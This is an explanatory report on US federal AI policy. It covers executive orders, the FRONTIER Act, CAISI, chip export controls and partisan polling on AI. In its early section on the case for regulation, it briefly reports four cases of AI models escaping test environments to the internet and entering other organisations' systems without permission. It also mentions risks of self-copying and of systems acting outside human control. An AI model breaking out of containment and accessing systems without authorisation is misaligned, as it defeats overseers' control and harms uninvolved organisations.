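# Should US federal AI policy be bipartisan and expert-led? What the choice means for frontier AI risks

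## What do "bipartisan" and "technocratic" mean for AI policy?

US federal AI policy consists of the laws, orders, rules and agreements through which the national government governs artificial intelligence. Americans disagree about what that policy should contain and who should make it. Some want the Democratic and Republican parties to settle it together, while others would let whichever party holds power carry out its own agenda. A separate disagreement is over how much scientists, engineers and other specialists should decide, and how much elected politicians should. Both disagreements matter greatly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build.

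Lawmakers tend to define frontier AI by the amount of computation used to train a model. California's law SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 100 septillion (10^26) operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, has the same threshold. Frontier risks are the severe harms that such models could cause or enable: large cyberattacks, biological weapons, and systems acting outside human control. Under the bill, a "catastrophic risk" is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation.

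There are two reasons for government to be involved. First, developers know more about their models than anyone else does and, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, do much of the safety testing themselves, so buyers, the public and Congress have little to check their assurances against. Second, the harm can fall on people who never used the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. A developer that delays a release for extra safety work bears the cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to others, so it has a reason to do less of that work than they would want.

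In *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, Mehlman and Perault (2024) described a camp of "AI regulation skeptics" who expect rules to slow innovation, protect large companies and burden startups. The knowledge gap also makes good rules hard to write. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* warns that if regulators tried to prescribe every technical safeguard, their framework could quickly become obsolete.

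### Four ways to make federal policy, and to undo it

A statute is a law that Congress passes. It needs a majority vote in both the House and the Senate, and the president's signature. A minority of senators can block the Senate vote by prolonging debate, which is called a filibuster, and ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 senators. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can still enact it with two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. Certain tax and spending bills can avoid the 60-vote requirement through a procedure called budget reconciliation, but the president can veto those too.

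These thresholds matter now because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 while Donald Trump, a Republican, remained president. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the result at 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 Democrats in the House. Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, calculated that when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, a united Democratic party will need four Republican senators to end debate, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Republicans can stall a bill with 41 senators and sustain a veto with 34.

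Going from four Republican senators to 11 may be easier than it looks. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republicans might move far enough from the Democrats' starting point to attract a dozen or more, because few senators sit in the ideological centre. A dozen would be enough to override a veto in the Senate. But voting to override a president of one's own party is harder than voting for a bill, and an override would still need 31 Republican votes in the House.

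The main reason to expect statutes to last is that repealing one requires passing another, which faces the same hurdles.

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it without one, so the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* describes such orders as potentially "impermanent". Three presidents in a row reversed one minor labour policy this way. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. Each of the three acted within six weeks of succeeding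 a president from the other party.

Congress can also pass a law to override an executive order that rests on authority it delegated to the president, but not one that rests on powers the Constitution gives the president alone, as the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* explains. The president can veto such a law, so a sitting president's orders are fairly safe from a hostile Congress, but the next president can revoke them. If Congress writes the text of an order into a statute, a later president cannot revoke it alone.

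An agency rule is a binding regulation that a federal agency issues under authority from a statute. The agency usually has to publish a proposal and take public comments before it can finalise a rule or repeal one. This makes a rule slower to reverse than an executive order, but easier to reverse than a statute. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a covered rule through a resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. If the resolution becomes law, the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" without new authorisation. The president must still sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto, so Stevenson expects the act to be more useful to Democrats in 2027 for forcing awkward votes than for changing policy.

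A voluntary agreement is a promise that companies make to the government or in its presence. Seven AI companies made such commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and six signed an accord at the Trump White House in September 2026. National Law Review notes that the 2026 document carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Such agreements can take only weeks to reach, and they can end without any formal act if a company stops complying or a president stops asking for compliance.

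States make AI policy too, and California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more of developers than Congress does, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. Since December 2025, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute, and reports EPIC's argument that the administration lacks the power to preempt state law this way. Preemption is therefore one of the things developers most want from Congress, and legislators can trade it for safety rules.

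### What counts as bipartisan

A policy is bipartisan when a meaningful share of each party backs it. The word can refer to votes, sponsorship, or shared drafting, and a policy can have one without the others.

Bipartisanship is easiest to measure in votes. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The vote was nearly unanimous, but senators could reject the moratorium without agreeing on what federal policy should be.

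Bipartisan sponsorship means that members of both parties put their names to a bill. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, whose statements appear in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But the House has 435 members, so the support of six is weak evidence of how the rest would vote.

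Shared drafting goes further, because members of both parties decide together what the text contains. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a joint draft of a broader bill for comment before introducing anything, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act came out of that work. Shared drafting can also break down after a bill has sponsors. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes.

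A statute does not have to be bipartisan. In December 2009 the Senate passed its version of the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, by 60 votes to 39, and all 60 members of the Democratic-aligned coalition had to vote together to end debate. A party that holds the presidency, the House and 60 Senate seats can legislate alone. Neither party is near that position now, so in practice a new AI statute in 2027 or 2028 would need votes from both.

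### How much the experts decide

A policy is technocratic to the extent that people chosen for their expertise, and not by election, decide it or strongly shape it. In the mildest form, experts advise and politicians decide. For example, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, credits "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the draft during the comment period. He is praising his own bill, but the procedure he describes is common.

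Experts have more influence when they set the standards that developers follow. The federal office closest to this role for AI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Private specialists can also do some of the work. The FRONTIER Act would create a licensing system for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the government licenses or recognises to audit AI developers. Congress would define the harm to avoid, and the auditors would work out how to test for it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model and campaigns for it, argues that competing auditors can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a law.

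A stronger arrangement would bar developers from releasing a model until experts approve it, much as drug companies need approval to sell a new medicine. This idea has supporters on both the right and the left. A group led by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, wants mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All*. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, has proposed testing high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release. Her plan would also require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to obtain a charter with the approval of Congress, so specialists would examine the technology and elected politicians would have a veto over the company.

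Experts have the most power when the president doesn't control their decisions. An independent agency is a federal body whose leaders the president cannot legally dismiss at will. The best-known example is the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. The FRONTIER Act would instead give the power to suspend a dangerous model to the secretary of commerce, a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss at any time.

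Giving specialists power carries a risk of regulatory capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The knowledge gap contributes to this risk, because a regulator that depends on developers for information, and perhaps for staff, may come to see problems as they do. Licensing also gives companies a motive to influence the regulator, since a company that holds a licence gains if its rivals struggle to get one. Mehlman and Perault reported that Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, raised this objection to licensing large AI developers. They also noted that a UK parliamentary report calling the risk "real and growing" cited both the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that rarely agrees with the firm.

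Industry involvement alone does not prove capture. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois, yet Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier safeguards, starting in 2028. The companies were dealing with elected legislators, who are also open to industry influence.

### Two separate choices

Bipartisan support for a policy does not determine how much experts decide, or vice versa. Recent federal AI policy has an example of each combination.

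| | Experts have a central role | Experts have little or no official role |
|---|---|---|
| One party's policy | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023): President Joe Biden directed agencies to work on AI standards and on safety testing, with developers sharing results | White House accord (September 2026): Trump and six companies agreed on voluntary controls |
| Support from both parties | FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026): sponsors from both parties would rely on licensed expert auditors | Senate vote of 99 to 1 (July 2025): senators removed a ban on state AI laws and set up no expert body |

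The accord is the hardest to classify. Its signatories promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, which gives experts a role. But each company picks its own, and Kumari notes that the document names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The FRONTIER Act's place in the table may also change. Trahan's revisions of November 2026 would expand the role of independent verification, and if she goes ahead without Obernolte, the bill will have become more technocratic and less bipartisan.

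## What happened to federal AI policy when the presidency changed hands?

Federal AI policy began with little conflict between the parties. In February 2019, during his first term, Trump signed an executive order that directed agencies to make AI a research priority and to open more government data to researchers. Biden never revoked it. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates AI research across the government, as part of the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, with votes from both parties. Counsel Stack's online copy of the US Code shows that the act is still in it, and Trump used the act's definition of AI in an order he signed in January 2025.

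These early measures promoted research and organised the work of agencies. They asked nothing of the companies that build frontier models.

### What Biden required of frontier developers

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it assigned tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 applied to developers. It gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term means, roughly, a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health.

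Until Commerce set its own technical definition, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected training from attack, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they secured those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to report any tests they had run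 on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself.

So the government would learn a good deal about frontier risks but gained no power to act on what it learned. Developers did not need approval to release a model, and section 4.2 did not allow Commerce to block a release.

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, called this a "significant overreach". It argued that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden was using it to regulate. A reasonable reply is that the act also lets the government collect information from industry, which is all that section 4.2 demanded.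 No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have required the reports every quarter, but it did not finalize the rule before Biden left office, so Trump had no final regulation to repeal.

### What Trump revoked and what he put in its place

Trump revoked Order 14110 within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. He used Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders on subjects from climate to policing. In a December 2025 order on state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" under Order 14179. But he did not sign Order 14179 until January 23, and its text refers to Biden's order as already revoked.

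Revoking an executive order does not automatically undo the guidelines, memos and offices that agencies created while it was in force. Order 14179 added a process for reviewing them. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, required Trump's advisers to review all actions taken under Biden's order and find any that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. If they couldn't do so at once, they had to grant whatever exemptions they could until they finished.

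The results were more mixed than the language suggests. For example, Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements, issued in April 2025, loosened the requirements but kept extra precautions for high-impact uses and the chief AI officers that Biden had made agencies appoint.

Trump also revoked Biden's last AI order, but not until July 2025, six months into his term. Biden had signed Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, to lease federal land for AI data centres and clean energy projects, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Trump's replacement order also offered federal land for data centres, but without the emphasis on clean energy.

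Order 14179 had also called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It recommended more than 90 federal actions under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most were meant to remove rules, speed up construction or help American companies sell abroad. Trump signed an order the same day to promote exports of complete American AI packages, with access to federal financing (govinfo).

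The Trump administration kept much of Biden's interest in testing frontier models, but its plan did not bring back compulsory reports from developers, including reports of test results. The plan recommended that the government work with developers to test these models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also recommended research on controlling AI systems, and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA.

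### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The government already had an office to do the testing, the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Accounts of when it began differ, partly because Commerce announced it before it had any leaders. In a press release from the same week as Order 14110, the Department of Commerce (2023) said it "will establish" the institute. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm note, dates the announcement to November 1, 2023.

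Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024. She had helped write Biden's order as a White House adviser. In the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly promised to prioritize the order's tasks for NIST, but she also wanted to make the institute "a long-term asset". Congress gave it $10 million to get started, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*.

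On August 29, 2024, the institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Section 4.2 of Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own tests, whereas these voluntary agreements let government scientists run tests themselves.

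Soon after Trump took office, the institute looked likely to close. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, and Kelly left on February 5, 2025, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The administration did not invite the institute's staff to that month's international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance argued that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

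Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the administration was reportedly about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would target staff on probation, who made up most of the AI Safety Institute because it was so new. Meyer concluded from these reports that the institute was "effectively done for", but his prediction turned out to be wrong.

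At his confirmation hearing, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, called NIST an "essential hub of knowledge" and said he wanted a light-touch approach to AI based on standards. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on June 3 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In it, Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

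Its mission did change. The original institute was supposed to develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content and, according to Akin Gump, to reduce algorithmic discrimination. Neither task is on the list the Department of Commerce published for CAISI. The new tasks include assessing Chinese and other rival AI systems, looking for hidden backdoors in them, and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome to American companies.

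Much of the work on frontier risks continued. CAISI stayed inside NIST, and Lutnick assigned it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples leave out systems acting outside human control, although Biden's order had covered models that could copy themselves. CAISI can still study that problem because the list is not exhaustive, but Lutnick did not make it a stated priority.

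The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also continued. CAISI renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Elon Musk's xAI was not among the developers that signed up to help the Biden-era institute.

### Why the institute survived when the order did not

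The law partly explains why the institute outlasted Biden's order. The order gave tasks to NIST, and Commerce chose to create an institute to carry them out. Revoking the order cancelled the tasks but did not close the institute, which required a separate decision. That decision would not have been difficult, because no statute required Commerce to keep the institute and Congress had provided money for only one fiscal year. The law therefore explains why the institute still existed on January 21, 2025, but not why it still existed that June.

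MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, attributed the institute's survival to support from "lawmakers, industry groups, and the public". The group had campaigned against the cuts and has an interest in believing that such support works, but its explanation fits what Lutnick did. The institute could not order companies to do anything, so they had little reason to want it gone, and they gained a single federal office to deal with. The administration could also use the institute's scientists to study Chinese models.

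By 2026 the White House had more use for those scientists. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported in May that the administration was considering executive action on cybersecurity and on approving new models before release. Trump had revoked Biden's milder reporting requirement less than 16 months earlier.

### Chip exports: reversals within one presidency

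Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, and American companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the best ones. Export controls on chips therefore affect which countries can build frontier AI. They are a useful second case because Trump has changed direction on them several times since returning to office.

Biden's Commerce Department set up the main controls in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the limits a year later. In January 2025, during Biden's last full week in office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to countries around the world. Trump kept the controls on China but dropped the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, his administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it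 in the meantime.

Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits on chip exports to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there, which halted sales. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, with 25% going to the government.

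On January 13, 2026, Commerce turned this into a rule. Until then, it had denied licences for chips of this class by default. It now reviews each application on its merits, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Exporters must certify that there are enough of the chips for American buyers and that their customers have adequate security, and an outside laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The next day, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imported AI chips not meant for American use. Since Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing, the government can collect its share at the border.

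The change has affected China's chip supply less than one would expect from the number of approvals. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, but none had shipped. Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments to China. On November 16, the administration tightened the controls again with an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

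### Congress tries to fix the limits in law

Many members of both parties wanted stricter export controls than Trump did. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, as part of the defence bill. It would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling to China. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and negotiators removed it from the final bill, as Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) recounts.

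Congress did pass another China measure. In 2023 Biden had ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, which the Treasury then implemented through rules. The defence act that Trump signed on December 18, 2025, wrote an updated version of those limits into statute. The new version added hypersonic weapons and supercomputing, covered five more countries, including Russia and Iran, and came with an authorisation of $150 million to carry it out, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). So within a year of revoking Biden's main AI order, Trump had joined a Republican Congress in giving another of Biden's policies a firmer legal basis than Biden had.

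In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill from its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, that would let Congress block chip exports by joint resolution. The main dispute was among Republicans, over how far Congress should limit a president of their own party. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post claiming the bill would tie the president's hands. The activist Laura Loomer warned that a Democratic House could use it to obstruct Trump's controls or even to approve sales. Mast dismissed her criticism as Nvidia's "lobbying talking points".

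The bill gained momentum in November 2026, after news broke that US officials suspected a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, of being a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing denied the allegation. Sponsors from both parties urged Congress to put three chip bills in the new defence bill, and the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House supported adding chip restrictions. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had supplied technical comments and some wording but had not endorsed the bills.

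The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict chip sales, the Chip Security Act would require ways to track chips sent abroad, and the MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed to include all three in the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had held its final vote. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures had a good chance of becoming law.

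The central ban may not outlast Trump's presidency, though. Eastland reports that it would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues had described an earlier draft as a permanent ban. If the 18 months began in December 2026, they would end in June 2028, about seven months before the next president takes office. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the ban would mostly keep him from reversing that position.

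Some critics think this kind of commitment is a mistake. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former member of Congress recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. Congress did not let the president relax those rules until January 2013, so a law that may have been harming American industry stayed in force for more than a decade.

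He fears the same will happen with chips. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. This is weaker evidence than the satellite case, because Beijing has been pushing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips anyway. But he is right that mistakes in a law are harder to fix when the law is hard to repeal.

### Did legal form or content decide what lasted?

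| Instrument | Legal form | Party origin | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on AI leadership (2019) | Executive order | Republican | Biden and Trump both left it in force |
| National AI Initiative Act (2020) | Statute | Both parties | Still in the US Code |
| Chip controls on China (2022) | Agency rules | Democratic | Trump kept the system but loosened it for H200-class chips |
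| Order 14110 (2023) | Executive order | Democratic | Trump revoked it after 448 days |
| AI Safety Institute (2023) | Office created by Commerce | Democratic | Lutnick renamed it CAISI and changed its mission |
| Limits on investment in China (2023) | Executive order and agency rule | Democratic | Congress wrote an updated version into statute |
| Testing agreements (2024) | Voluntary agreements | Democratic | CAISI renegotiated them and added three companies |
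| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Agency rule | Democratic | The Trump administration stopped enforcing it |
| H200 export rule (2026) | Agency rule | Republican | In force, though Nvidia halted shipments |

Legal form alone did not decide which federal AI policies survived a change of president. Executive orders and voluntary agreements should have been the first to disappear, yet the 2019 order has outlasted two changes of president, and the testing agreements, which any company could have abandoned, now cover more developers than they did under Biden. Biden's agency rules had very different fates even though they shared the same legal form.

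The content of the policies explains more of the pattern. The Biden policies that survived either restricted China or relied on American developers to cooperate voluntarily. The reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110 was the only policy in the table that placed a duty on developers because their models might be dangerous, and the AI Action Plan did not replace it.

Legal form still matters. Trump could cancel the reporting duty on his own because it rested on an executive order and an unfinished rule. If Congress had put the same duty in a statute, he would have needed Congress to repeal it, although he could have enforced it weakly. The table can't show how well such a law would have held up, because its only statute from before 2025 placed no requirements on developers, and Congress has not yet passed a law requiring them to report on the dangers of their frontier models.

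## Is AI becoming a party issue?

AI is becoming a party issue, but the parties are still closer on it than on climate change or gun control. Democratic voters worry more about AI than Republican voters, and many Democrats campaigned against the technology industry in 2026 while Trump defended it. Yet most voters in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, though members of each party disagree among themselves about how to do that.

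An issue becomes polarised when opinions on it split along party lines. This often happens through partisan cues, which are signals from party leaders about which side their supporters should take. Few people have detailed views on how to test an AI model, so many may adopt the views of politicians they already trust.

### How a new issue acquires party sides

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examined how state legislators dealt with AI from 2019 to 2022, when it had no clear party sides. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators. Only 129 legislative offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. They also traced four cases in which Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed laws regulating AI. From this evidence they describe four things that can start a party fight over a bill:

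- The definition of the problem. Legislators from both parties worried about secretive software, but they split when a bill's supporters described the problem as racial discrimination.
- The policy tool. Republicans were more willing to make companies disclose information than to give government more power over them.
- The stakeholders, meaning the groups that take part. Civil rights groups and business associations tend to pull the parties apart, while academics can appeal to both.
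- The policy area. A bill about police use of AI can inherit the parties' existing positions on policing.

All four mattered in Idaho. In 2019 Representative Chaney, a Republican, proposed a law on risk-assessment software, which helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. His first version required evidence that the software was free of bias. At a committee hearing, the bill's supporters argued that the software could introduce racial bias. Representative Hartgen, who opposed the bill, replied that the software did not consider race or nationality. A witness for the state's criminal defence lawyers called bias in the software "theoretical" and said that cash bail was the real unfairness.

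Chaney and his allies then redefined the problem, stressing that nobody outside the company could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. They also dropped the requirement to show that the software was unbiased, but kept a duty to open its documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The bill had narrowly passed the committee, but the full legislature approved the new version unanimously.

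The stakeholders were unusual too. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill, because its members would lose business if courts used software to release more people without bail. So an established industry was asking a Republican legislature to regulate a new one. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. This broadened the debate from criminal justice to government use of AI and interested some legislators who had opposed the bill.

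The drawback of the compromise was that the final law let people inspect the software but did not require anyone to show that it was fair.

In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required employers that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

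In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican support after six academics spoke or wrote in favour of it. They may have helped, but the second bill dealt with schools and police rather than private insurers, so comparing the votes doesn't show how much difference the academics made.

In the survey, 65% of the legislators who answered thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on how to regulate it, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation to looser oversight or self-regulation. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of expanding the government's AI capacity and expertise. This gap is a problem for technocratic policy, which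 usually requires the government to employ specialists. Republicans were more open to outside specialists than to government ones, and they ranked academics about as highly as Democrats did on ethical and security questions.

Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on mild measures may be a "pseudo-consensus". A Republican may accept a disclosure rule because it requires little of companies, while a Democrat may see it as a first step toward stronger rules.

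The survey's 129 responses included only about 43 Democrats, so even in a random sample a party gap of less than about 18 points could be due to chance. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the parties agree. The legislators who replied may also have been unusually interested in AI, and 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that failed because of party conflict. None of the four cases concerned frontier AI, and legislators answered the survey before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The four triggers are still useful for interpreting what happened in 2026.

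### What Democratic and Republican voters think

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast". About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Most Democrats and most Republicans supported both priorities (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

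The parties differed more when pollsters asked about the pace of AI, its effects on society or data centres. In the table, the figures on pace come from the AP-NORC poll. Those on data centres come from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. The rest come from an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

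| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 24% | 16 |

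Majorities of both parties also saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the frontier risk that has worried the public most. Among all adults, 73% rated this risk as high, compared with 33% for extinction. So a bill about cyberattacks might pass Congress more easily than one about human extinction, even if the same safety tests would help with both.

The gap on inequality is the widest in the table, and it may be new. In December 2025, a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters found "rare bipartisan agreement" on the subject, with more than four in ten Democrats and Republicans alike expecting AI to widen the income gap. A poll ten months later found the parties 30 points apart. The two polls asked different questions of different groups, so comparing them can't prove that opinion shifted. But economic inequality has long divided the parties, and Democrats spent much of 2026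 attacking AI billionaires, so a growing gap would be unsurprising.

Voters also agree more about caution than about who should enforce it. In the same Fox News poll, about eight in ten favoured a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. A politician who wants government approval before every major release and one who trusts companies to test their own models could both claim to speak for the majority who want caution.

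### Do voters follow their party on AI?

In 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested whether partisan cues change opinion by showing students the same welfare policies with different party labels. Students tended to support whichever proposal their own party backed, even when it was more generous or stricter than they would normally want.

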